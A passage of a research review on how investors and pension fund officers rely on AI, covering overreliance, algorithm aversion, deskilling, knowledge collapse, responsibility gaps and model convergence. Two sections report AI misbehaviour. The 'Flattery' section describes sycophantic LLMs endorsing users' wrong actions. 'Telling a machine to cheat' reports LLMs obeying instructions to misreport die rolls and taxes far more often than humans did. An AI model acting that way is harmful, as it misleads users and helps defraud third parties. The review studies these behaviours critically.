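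A later deadline might not be enough to keep the pension fund officer, who had sixty names to clear by Friday, from relying too much on machine advice. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure made them less accurate in general, but there was no reliable evidence that it changed how well they separated good advice from bad. Participants followed 72.3 percent of wrong answers under time pressure and 74.6 percent without it.

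The third experiment, with 450 people, tested the effect of money and feedback. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. When people in this group consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of all its advice.

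Participants received money and feedback together, so we can't tell which one helped. Feedback seems especially important because it showed people that this chatbot was often wrong. But money and feedback also raised accuracy on a puzzle answered without the chatbot, from 42.4 to 64.2 percent. When the chatbot was wrong, rewarded people got 45.5 percent right, almost 19 points below their accuracy alone, while unrewarded people were about 12 points below theirs. This comparison is rough because each person answered only one puzzle alone, but it suggests that motivated people had more right answers to lose when the chatbot was wrong.

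Shaw and Nave show that people adopt a chatbot's wrong answers, but "surrender" is an interpretation of why they do. Someone may read the chatbot's explanation carefully, find it convincing and make the same mistake. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and in the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. These are correlations, so even if a fund could raise an officer's test score, the officer wouldn't necessarily follow fewer wrong answers.

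### Five experiments on controversial shares

None of this involved a moral decision, but *Robo-investment aversion* (Niszczota and Kaszás, 2020) did study morally controversial shares. In its five experiments, 3,828 people recruited online generally preferred humans to algorithms as investment managers. The average effect against algorithms was *d* = −0.39, meaning that the averages for humans and algorithms differed by about four tenths of the typical spread of answers.

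In the first experiment, 466 people imagined that a fund manager or a computer algorithm could exclude companies from their pension fund for moral reasons. They rated how permissible this was on a scale from 1 to 5. The fund manager scored 2.95 and the algorithm 2.64 (*d* = −0.25). Telling some participants that exclusions might slightly reduce their pension made no significant difference. The fund manager also scored just below the midpoint, so participants weren't keen on a human making moral choices for them either.

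The second experiment compared controversial industries with ordinary ones, using 1,231 people. People minded the algorithm less for controversial shares (*d* = −0.47) than for ordinary ones (*d* = −0.74), the opposite of what we would expect if they distrust machines for lacking morals. Niszczota and Kaszás suggest that excluding tobacco is a simple rule that any program can follow, whereas finding the wrongdoers among car manufacturers takes judgement. This distinction is sensible and resembles the one between Norway's coal criterion and the word "contributed", but the researchers thought of it afterwards and didn't test it. They had also told only the people who rated controversial shares that the exclusions would be for moral reasons, so the groups differed in more than the type of share.

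In the third experiment, 683 people rated whether a manager should be free to exclude controversial companies and whether the manager should be free to invest *more* in them. They objected to the algorithm in both cases, slightly more strongly to letting it invest more (*d* = −0.88) than to letting it exclude companies (*d* = −0.75).

In the other two experiments, people chose an adviser instead of rating one. The choice was between a neural network and a group of people who knew something about investing, both predicting share prices from past prices. In the fourth experiment, 705 people could double their pay by picking the more accurate adviser. Overall, 52 percent chose the neural network, so there was no general aversion to it. But only 47.8 percent chose it for controversial shares, compared with 56.5 percent for ordinary ones.

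In the fifth experiment, the researchers truthfully told 743 people that the humans and the algorithm had performed about equally well overall. This time 57.3 percent chose the humans, and it made no difference whether the shares were controversial (57.0 percent) or ordinary (57.6 percent).

In the fourth experiment, the moral character of the shares mattered and people had no general dislike of algorithms, while in the fifth, people did have a general dislike and the moral character of the shares did not matter. Niszczota and Kaszás think that many people in the fourth experiment expected the algorithm to be more accurate, and that the dislike reappeared once the fifth experiment removed this advantage. They may be right, but the fifth experiment also removed the bonus for choosing well and used a differently selected group of human advisers, and any of these changes could have mattered.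 When the researchers combined the two experiments, a small general aversion remained and the difference between controversial and ordinary shares was no longer significant.

The evidence that people dislike algorithms *because* a decision is moral is therefore weak. One experiment supports the claim, one found no difference, and one suggests the opposite. The evidence for a general dislike is better, but the size of that dislike is uncertain. The average of −0.39 assumes that all five experiments measured the same effect, although their results ranged from +0.08 to −0.81. If the true effect varies between experiments, the average is −0.36, with a plausible range of −0.64 to −0.08. The result most favourable to algorithms came from the only experiment that paid people for choosing the better adviser.

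But paying people doesn't always cure the aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2022) gave people tasks in spreading investments and paid them according to the results. People could do the tasks themselves or use a robo-adviser, a program that chooses investments for its user. The program always made the choice with the highest expected payment, yet people used it only about 40 percent of the time. In this experiment, where a right answer existed, the common mistake was relying on the program too little.

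### Objecting to the machine and following it

People dislike letting a machine choose investments, yet they follow a chatbot's wrong answers four times out of five. These findings seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. In their first three experiments, Niszczota and Kaszás asked who *should* make a decision, while Shaw and Nave observed what people did with an answer already on the screen. A pension fund officer could sincerely say in a survey that no computer should decide which companies are ethical, then mark a company as clean after a program reports "no sign of forced labour". The officer wouldn't feel that this was delegating a moral decision, because the program had only reported a fact and the officer had made the final click.

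Having the final say seems to make people more accepting of algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. They tested this explanation only on forecasts without a moral side. It would be useful to know whether people who object to an algorithm excluding companies would stop objecting if they could overrule one exclusion in twenty.

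Another likely reason is effort, since an officer who rejects an answer usually has to find a better one, while accepting it takes a second. The experiment with money and feedback partly supports this, because people rejected more wrong answers when they had a reason to try. The experiment with time pressure adds little support, because people with only 30 seconds did not become noticeably less selective, as they should have if effort were the only reason.

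Researchers have measured trust more often than they have changed it. The executives in Keding and Meissner saw the AI as more trustworthy and also favoured the investment more, but people who like a recommendation may come to trust whoever made it. The bank experiment gives better evidence because the researchers randomly chose who would hear about a banker. It shows that the adviser's identity can change what people do when the advice stays the same.

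These experiments did not directly test whether officers follow the program because a moral question looks like a factual one. To test this, a researcher could give two groups of officers the same file and the same program, but show one group "no sign of forced labour" and the other "this company is ethically acceptable". If the second group checked more, the wording of the program's output would matter as much as its accuracy.

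The two sets of results may also differ partly because attitudes changed between them. Niszczota and Kaszás published in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, and described an algorithm to some participants as a sequence of steps "similar to a recipe". Americans have since rated moral advice from GPT-4o slightly above a newspaper ethicist's. People who have used chatbots may object less to a machine making moral choices than the earlier participants did.

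### The missing experiment

The experiments cover different parts of the problem, and none covers all of it:

| Experiment | Real money at stake in the investment? | Moral stake? | LLM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keding and Meissner, research and development | No | No | No |
| Study of 140 executives, new technology | No | No | No |
| Nvidia forecasts | No | No | Yes, without live data |
| Yang and colleagues, personal loans | Yes, supplied by the researchers | No | No |
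| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | No investment | No | Yes, GPT-4o |
| Niszczota and Kaszás, controversial shares | No, but one experiment paid for choosing the better adviser | Yes | No |
| Filiz and colleagues, robo-adviser | Payment depended on the result | No | No |

None of these studies combines a real investment, a moral stake and a current LLM. Anyone who says that investors rely too much on AI in moral decisions is extrapolating from puzzles, loans and invented scenarios. The puzzle studies make overreliance on AI's factual findings likely enough to take seriously, but a fund can't use them to estimate how often it happens among its own staff.

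A fund could measure whether its officers rely too much on a program by testing them on companies where it already knows the answer. The officers would write down a judgement before seeing the program's, and the fund would count how often they then changed their own. This would work for factual findings such as forced labour, but not for the decision to sell, because there is no known correct answer to check it against.

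Better programs will make the count harder to interpret. Suppose a program is right about 980 of 1,000 companies, and an officer accepts all 1,000 reports without checking any. The officer gets 98 percent right, which is probably better than the officer could do alone. But if ten minutes of searching would have exposed each of the 20 errors, the officer has over-relied on the program in all 20 cases where that was possible. Errors are also so rare that the officer may not meet one for months, and so has little reason to start checking. The fund may reasonably decide that 50 searches for each error found is too much work, but it should take into account that some of the 20 wrong reports concern workers.

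## Does reliance on machines weaken judgement and agency?

An officer who follows one wrong report makes one mistake. But if working with the program also weakens the officer's judgement, even its correct reports do harm. Experienced officers could lose their skill, and new officers could fail to acquire it. Even if officers keep all their skills, their decisions could stop being their own. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others, and hardly any of it comes from investors.

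### Endoscopists without their AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors called endoscopists use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists performed *without* AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced a system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that these doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after.

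The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the examinations. But nobody assigned patients at random, so the season or a change in the kind of patient could explain some of it. For example, if the doctors reserved the AI for the patients who worried them most, they would have found fewer growths in the unassisted examinations even if their skills had not declined.

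In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
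| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The trial therefore can't rule out a moderate loss, though the Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside this range. (The two studies counted different growths, so the comparison is rough.)

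Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so skill may fade while doctors use AI and return after they stop. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI, since they found no more growths with it than without it. The pension fund is more like the Polish centres, because its officer uses the program for most companies and has to work without it when a company has published nothing for it to read.

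Performance can also drop within a single session. In a randomised experiment, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) gave some people AI help with reading problems and then took it away. All 168 people in the analysis had already solved a similar problem alone. On the last three problems, people whose AI help had been removed solved 76 percent, compared with 89 percent for those who never had it, and they skipped more. One session is too short to forget how to read, so the people who lost AI help had probably lost some willingness to try rather than a skill.

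### Learning less in less time

The evidence about newcomers is stronger because researchers can randomly assign who learns with AI. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a short presentation on an AI topic. Half could use ChatGPT, and the rest had to study without it. On a surprise test about 45 days later, the ChatGPT users got 57.5 percent right and the others 68.5 percent.

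Barcaui treats this as faster forgetting, but nobody tested the students when they finished studying, so the ChatGPT users may have learned less in the first place. They reported studying for 3.2 hours on average, and the others for 5.8. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and it covered all the topics although each student had presented only one. Nobody checked whether the other half avoided chatbots, but secret use would probably have made the gap smaller.

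In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software developers complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards and the others scored 67 percent, with the largest gap in debugging (finding errors in code). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

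The developers without AI ran into more errors, and The Decoder reports that this apparently helped them understand the library. Anthropic, where the researchers worked, acknowledges in its own summary that people also need to be able to find errors to supervise an AI's work. The same problem could arise at the fund, where an officer who has never traced a factory's ownership won't know where a program's report on it is likely to be wrong.

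Asking the AI only conceptual questions seems to have preserved learning. However, the developers chose how to use the AI, and those who asked such questions may already have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month on the job.

We can't tell from these trials how the skills of whole professions are changing. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that we can't tell from current measurements either, because records of AI use show what people produce with the machine, not what they could do without it.

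### How a profession could forget

Newcomers also can't learn on the job if firms don't hire them. *The Perils of Declining Judgment in the Age of AI* (2026), a blog essay from CFA Institute, an association that runs exams for investment professionals, claims that firms adopting AI hire fewer junior employees and so weaken the apprenticeships that pass on unwritten knowledge. Its only citation for this is "SSRN, 2026". The only paper in its reference list that links to SSRN, an archive of working papers, is Shaw and Nave's study, which is about puzzles and chatbots, not hiring. Even a well-documented fall in junior hiring might not be due to AI, since firms also hire fewer juniors when business is bad.

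A more worrying possibility is that a profession loses knowledge even though everyone in it acts sensibly. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it derives its result from assumptions rather than observations.

In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. At the fund, general knowledge would include how suppliers hide forced labour, and particular knowledge would be what one supplier is doing. An officer who investigates a supplier learns some of both, but benefits mainly from getting that case right. The general lesson mostly helps other people later.

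When an AI system gives the officer a good answer about the particular supplier, investigating becomes less worthwhile, so the officer does less of it and fewer general lessons reach the community. Old lessons also go out of date as suppliers find new tricks. With less general knowledge, the next officers get less out of each investigation, so they investigate even less.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of general knowledge, X, by its precision, which is high when the community's picture of the world has little error. The stock changes according to

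1/X(next) = 1/(X + L) + D

where L is what the current period's learning adds and D is how much the world changes. Suppose D is 0.5 and X is 1. If L is also 1, the stock stays at 1. If AI cuts L to 0.5 and it stays there, the stock shrinks and settles at about 0.78. In the model, however, L depends on X, so a smaller stock reduces learning again and the stock can keep falling.

Whether collective knowledge falls to zero depends on how much people cut their effort when its benefit falls. The cost of effort *e* in the model is *e*^α/α, and a community can get stuck at zero knowledge only if α is below 1.25. At that value, a 1 percent fall in the benefit of extra effort cuts effort by 4 percent, and below it the cut is larger. If the cut is smaller than 4 percent, knowledge can shrink but never disappears. According to the Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?*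 (2026), mandatory training protects knowledge in this way in some professions. The same is presumably true of investment analysts who have to pass exams.

The model also assumes that knowledge of the particular case is worthless without general knowledge. That assumption is too strong for the fund, because an officer who knows nothing about forced labour can still obey a correct instruction to sell. A fund without general knowledge could keep using its program, but would no longer notice when the program was wrong. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical generations that never overlap, which leaves out older people who teach younger ones. This is a good objection as long as the fund still employs younger people. Acemoglu and colleagues cite another model, by Ide (2025), in which automating entry-level work does harm because novices no longer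 learn from experts.

The Stone Center concludes that regulators should consider temporarily banning AI that gives such personalised advice, then permanently capping its accuracy. For forced labour, this would mean leaving some workers undiscovered so that officers keep practising, which would be hard to justify to those workers. A less drastic implication of the model is that pooling knowledge always helps. Norway's Council on Ethics pooled knowledge in this way while it still published its reasoning.

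### Practice in moral judgement

Even if a fund uses the program only to gather facts and leaves the moral weighing to people, their judgement may still weaken. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor follows Aristotle in arguing that people learn moral judgement as they learn a craft, by practising it repeatedly in real situations. If machines take away the occasions for practice, people can lose moral skill or never develop it. She also thinks that technology can create new occasions for practice, so the loss isn't inevitable.

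Gathering facts is one of these occasions. An officer who reads interviews with workers whose employer has locked away their passports learns what "forced labour" means for the people who do it. If a machine gathers the facts and reports only "forced labour: moderate risk", the officer still has to weigh that risk against other things, but may weigh it less well without that experience.

I find this plausible, but none of the trials above measured moral judgement, and a researcher would have to define good moral judgement before measuring it. It would be easier to measure a part of it, such as how often an officer notices unprompted that nobody asked the villagers for their consent. Vallor's argument also depends on the old work having been good practice, and clearing sixty names by Friday probably taught officers little about right and wrong.

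Losing moral skill is different from losing authorship of one's decisions. A trustee may be able to explain why evicting a village is wrong, and still vote for whichever mine the program recommends and find reasons afterwards. One test is whether the trustee would have voted for the other mine if the program had recommended it. If so, and the facts and the trustee's values were the same, the program determined the vote. Shaw and Nave's "cognitive surrender" is a similar idea, but they studied it using puzzles with right answers, and those answers didn't express anybody's values.

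### Flattery

A machine can also affect authorship by agreeing too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 LLMs endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of them.

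In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering model or one adjusted not to flatter. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The comparison didn't include people who used no model, so part of the difference may come from the adjusted model making people doubt themselves.

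Developers may have made newer models less flattering, but users prefer agreement, which gives developers a commercial reason not to go too far. Suppose the fund's trustees want to keep their shares in a profitable company and ask a model whether the company's promise to reform is good enough. A flattering answer would be that their patience is reasonable. The decision would still feel like theirs because it follows their own inclination, but they would have lost the doubt that might have changed it. Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict. In the trustees' case, the other people are the company's workers.

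This extrapolates from private quarrels, and trustees, unlike the participants, have colleagues who can object. But those colleagues may find it harder to object after a model has produced well-written praise for the plan.

### A hundred funds with the same blind spot

Models may also make different investors think alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 LLMs open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

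Two answers can score above 0.8 for similarity and still express different ideas, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean they are 80 percent the same. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 to 32 percent of pairs expressing different ideas scored above 0.8, partly because answers to the same request share a topic and a format. The pairs in the original study by Jiang and colleagues exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But Jiang and colleagues didn't give people the same requests, so we can't say whether models resemble each other more than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts made the answers more varied.

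Pension funds that rely on the same model can all make the same mistake about a company. Suppose 100 funds each use a program that misses forced labour at one in ten of the companies where it exists. If the programs make their mistakes independently, about ten funds miss the forced labour at any given company and about 90 find it. Those 90 sell the shares or question the company, and the other ten soon hear about it. If all the funds use one model on the same documents, they all miss the forced labour at one in ten of these companies, and none of them questions the company about it.

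Each fund's program is 90 percent accurate in both cases, so no fund can discover the problem by testing its own program. False alarms can also be shared. If the model confuses an innocent supplier with a guilty one of a similar name, 100 funds may exclude the innocent supplier at once, and no other investor's research will contradict them. The funds also share the weight the model gives to different values, so a model that gives a lot of weight to emissions could lead every fund to finance the northern mine and evict the village.

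Human analysts aren't independent either, since they read the same newspapers and buy the same ESG ratings. But rating agencies frequently disagree, which gives some protection, because a company that one agency misjudges may look suspicious to another. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds in a theoretical model that replacing specialised local sources of pooled knowledge with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect. A fund would be making such a replacement if it dropped a trade union's database of garment factories on the assumption that its LLM already contained the same information.

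Investors could measure how often two models miss the same companies by running both on companies where investigators have already found forced labour. If each model misses 10 percent of these companies and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same company in about 1 percent of cases. If both miss the same company in 8 percent of cases, a second model adds little protection.

Flattery and convergence are partly opposing risks. A model may give every fund the same answer to a neutral question, but if the prompt reveals what each fund's trustees want, it may agree with them instead. Telling a model about a fund's values to get a less generic answer therefore makes flattery more likely.

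### The CFA Institute essay

The CFA Institute essay combines most of these worries into one argument about investing. Investors succeed by interpreting evidence better than others. AI lets them process more information, but they increasingly consume its output passively, which weakens their incentive to learn. With less knowledge of their own, they depend more on AI, which flatters them and gives everyone similar answers. The essay concludes that AI should broaden the evidence people use to decide, not replace their own inquiry.

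The argument is coherent, but its evidence comes from elsewhere:

| Claim in the essay | Evidence it cites | Whom the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from AI vanish when the tool is gone | Barcaui | Business students |
| People accept AI output without scrutiny | Shaw and Nave | People solving puzzles |
| Reliance on AI can make knowledge collapse | Acemoglu and colleagues | Nobody (a model) |
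| AI flatters its users | Cheng and colleagues | People in personal conflicts |
| Different models give similar output | Jiang and colleagues | LLMs answering open-ended requests |

The essay goes beyond these sources when it says that a decline in critical thinking and decision-making is already evident. It cites Cheng and colleagues for this, but they measured how people saw their own quarrels. It also says that AI users' ideas remain alike after they stop using the tool, and cites a paper on ScienceDirect, a publisher's website. The only such paper in its reference list is Barcaui's, which didn't measure how alike the students' ideas were. The reference list also credits the knowledge-collapse paper to Chatterji and others, although the text names the right authors.

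### What about calculators?

People have delegated mental work to calculators and spreadsheets for decades, and investment analysis has not collapsed. The CFA Institute essay accepts that earlier tools let people turn to more valuable work while they kept learning. Barcaui replies that a calculator takes over one task, whereas a chatbot can take over comprehension as well. This is a real difference, but people don't have to use a chatbot that way. Someone who uses one only to add up a column learns as much as they would with a calculator.

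Calculators probably made people worse at long division. Hardly anyone minds, because analysts don't need long division to notice that a calculator's answer is absurd, or to decide what to do with the answer. But officers do need to know how to trace a factory's owners, because they use that skill to judge whether the program's report is believable. Losing a skill is harmless when nobody needs it to check the tool, to work without the tool, or to do the part of the work that people still do.

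Whether delegation frees attention for harder questions depends on what people do with the time they save. Barcaui's students studied for 2.6 hours less, and nothing in their test scores suggests that they spent those hours on harder questions about AI. Shen and Tamkin's developers saved no significant time on average, so they had little attention to redirect. But in both studies the AI did work that the learners would otherwise have done themselves. When Norway's fund has an LLM search local-language newspapers for news of a small company the fund bought yesterday, the LLM may be doing work that no analyst had time for. If so, the search deprives no one of practice, and it can give analysts more difficult cases to think about.

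The same program would do harm if those analysts stopped opening the newspaper articles and read only its summaries. A fund could test for this harm with the kind of research Fan proposes, which links records of how people use AI to separate tests of what they can do without it. Fan would also randomly vary whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. If staff who get hints stay as good at unaided investigation as before, while those who get answers become worse, the fund will know that the harm comes from how the program helps rather than from having a program at all.

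## Who answers for a decision the machine made?

Suppose the clothing company stays in the pension fund's portfolio, and a year later labour inspectors prove that one of its suppliers used forced labour. The supplier is mainly to blame for the harm to the workers. But the fund had promised its members not to profit from forced labour, and it lost a year in which it could have put pressure on the company. Four parties contributed to that mistake: the officer who marked the company as clean, the fund, the data provider that sold it the documents, and the developer of the LLM that read them.

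### Four candidates for blame

The officer could have found a public report in ten minutes and didn't look. That is a reason to blame the officer, but spending ten minutes on each of the sixty names would have taken ten hours. If the list arrived on Thursday morning and was due on Friday, the officer could at most have chosen sensibly which names to check and told someone there was no time for the rest.

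The fund set that deadline and chose the program. If it never tested the program on known cases, it was careless, even in the years when the program made no mistakes. If it did test the program, paid for some random inspections and knowingly accepted a low error rate, it may have done nothing wrong, but it would still owe its members an explanation.

The data provider is more to blame if it promised to cover the local press and then dropped the one newspaper that reported the locked doors than if it warned the fund that it had no sources in that region. The developer knew least about this decision, since it had never heard of the supplier. But it is partly to blame too if it knew that its model tends to write "no sign of forced labour" about files that don't mention labour, and sold the model for screening without a warning.

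All four could be to blame at once, because one party's fault doesn't by itself reduce another's. The fund's carelessness excuses the officer only to the extent that it made checking harder. All four may also have taken reasonable care, and the program's assessment of the company may still have been wrong.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines will make this last possibility common. In his view, we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, and having control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. An operating manual normally passes control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the machine will do. If a candle burns down a house during ordinary use, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no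 one expects candles to explode.

Matthias thinks a machine that keeps learning breaks this arrangement. He imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic by trial and error and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. No operator told the lift to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias uses the term *responsibility gap* for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

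An LLM doesn't usually retrain itself on each company it reads about, so the fund's program differs from the lift. But nobody, including its developer, can predict which file it will misread. The argument's weakness is that the fund doesn't need to predict this. If it knows the program misses one guilty company in ten, it can decide whether to use the program, which reports to recheck and what to tell its members.

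Matthias considers a similar reply about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, which is that a human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects the reply because the machine is meant for places that have no expert. The pension fund does have experts. It may not have enough of them to check thousands of companies, but it could choose to own fewer.

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts the replies to Matthias into three groups: some doubt that the gaps exist, some accept them without much concern, and some are concerned. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* belongs to the first group because it argues that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with the new machines.

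Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that when an AI system causes harm, an *abundance* of people are responsible. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, and the child's parents are entitled to ask him what happened and whether he took care. Kiener concludes that someone is *answerable* for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they met that obligation in full. Many people help to build, test and operate an AI system, so many are answerable when it causes harm.

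This doesn't quite contradict Matthias if "responsible" means blameworthy in his argument and answerable in Kiener's. Many people may owe an answer even if nobody is to blame. Kiener's condition is also hard to apply to the pension fund, because the fund didn't cause the forced labour. The fund is clearly answerable to its members, because it did cause the broken promise. Whether it also owes the workers an answer depends on whether profiting from a harm creates the same obligation as causing one, and Kiener's argument from the lorry driver doesn't settle that.

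Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish several responsibility gaps, two of which can occur separately at the fund: a gap in *culpability*, where there is nobody to blame, and a gap in *accountability*, where nobody can explain the decision. If the officer's only reason for clearing the company was the program's report, and nobody knows why the program produced it, the accountability gap opened when the officer ticked the box and would exist even if the report had been right.

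John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome when morality presents us with tragic choices, and that autonomous machines let us embrace them. The trustees choosing between the two mines might be relieved to let the program decide about the village. But whoever set the program's weights had already made that choice and would still be responsible for it, though using the program would make this harder to see.

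### The moral crumple zone

An organisation that has to name a culprit may choose the person closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an association of ethnographers who work in industry, a *moral* crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when the whole system fails.

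In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's term only partly fits this case, because the driver was watching a television programme on her phone when she could have been watching the road. Still, Uber had given one person the tedious job of monitoring a car that rarely needed intervention.

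The pension fund's officer is in a similar position. The fund's procedures require an officer to approve every company, so after the inspectors' findings the trustees can say that the officer failed to follow procedure. If they replaced the officer, the new one would get the same program and sixty companies to review by Friday. To tell whether the officer is a crumple zone, the trustees could ask whether a careful person with the same time, information and authority would have caught the error. If not, blaming the officer protects the arrangement that caused the error.

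Officers can also use the machine to avoid blame, a suspicion raised in research on executives who delegate. Both kinds of evasion are plausible, so it helps to know how people act when they can delegate a decision and how they judge someone who has.

### Telling a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten private die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Someone who rolled a 2 could report a 6 and earn four extra cents. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

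| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, some could choose whether to use a machine. About half of them did, and their honesty rates were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating. Someone who writes "if I roll a 2, report a 6" has to see that it is a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine.

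Some of the fall in honesty to 15 percent could come from the number of dishonest options. The dial had seven settings, so if only the accuracy end counted as honest, a person who set it at random would count as honest about 14 percent of the time. With three sets of examples, one of them honest, a person choosing at random would count as honest 33 percent of the time. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

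In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human and for an LLM. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those written for humans and those written for LLMs. But the LLMs were more likely to carry out requests to cheat. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time when told to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent. The humans often refused, even though refusing could cost them money. When the researchers replaced the dice with a tax that went to the Red Cross, the LLMs obeyed about 60 percent of the instructions to cheat fully. Across both tasks, the humans obeyed between 25 and 40 percent of such instructions.

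A reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity reduced cheating less than a flat ban on misreporting added to the user's own instructions. This makes prevention difficult for a fund, which would have to foresee each kind of wrongdoing to ban it. The models tested are old, and newer ones may refuse more often, though the 2026 fraud experiment described earlier suggests that many still don't.

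A head of investments would probably never tell an analyst to ignore a report of locked doors, and an analyst told to do so could object. But the same person might well set the screening program to "fewer false alarms" because the flags take up so much time, and the program might then filter out that report. This extrapolates from a few cents on a die roll to a fund's policy, but it suggests that trustees assigning blame should ask who set the program's goal as well as who read its output.

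### Rewarding luck

*Ain’t blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) tested whether investors blame people less for losses that an algorithm caused. In the experiment, a principal entrusted money to an agent, who could choose how much to put in a risky asset or let an algorithm choose. The asset returned 250 percent with a probability of one third and otherwise lost everything. The principal could add up to 50 points to the agent's pay or take up to 50 away. Some principals made this decision before they knew the result of the investment, and others did so afterwards.

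Principals who didn't know the result gave about 21 points on average. Those who knew the investment had succeeded gave about 12 more, and those who knew it had failed gave about 9 fewer. The agent couldn't influence the result once the money was invested, so the principals were rewarding and punishing luck. This is *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

It made no significant difference whether the agent or the algorithm had chosen the amount. Agents didn't use the algorithm to avoid blame either, since about half of them used it whether or not the principal would know the result. But this algorithm picked at random from amounts that other people had chosen earlier. Principals might treat an agent differently for relying on a program that looks like an expert.

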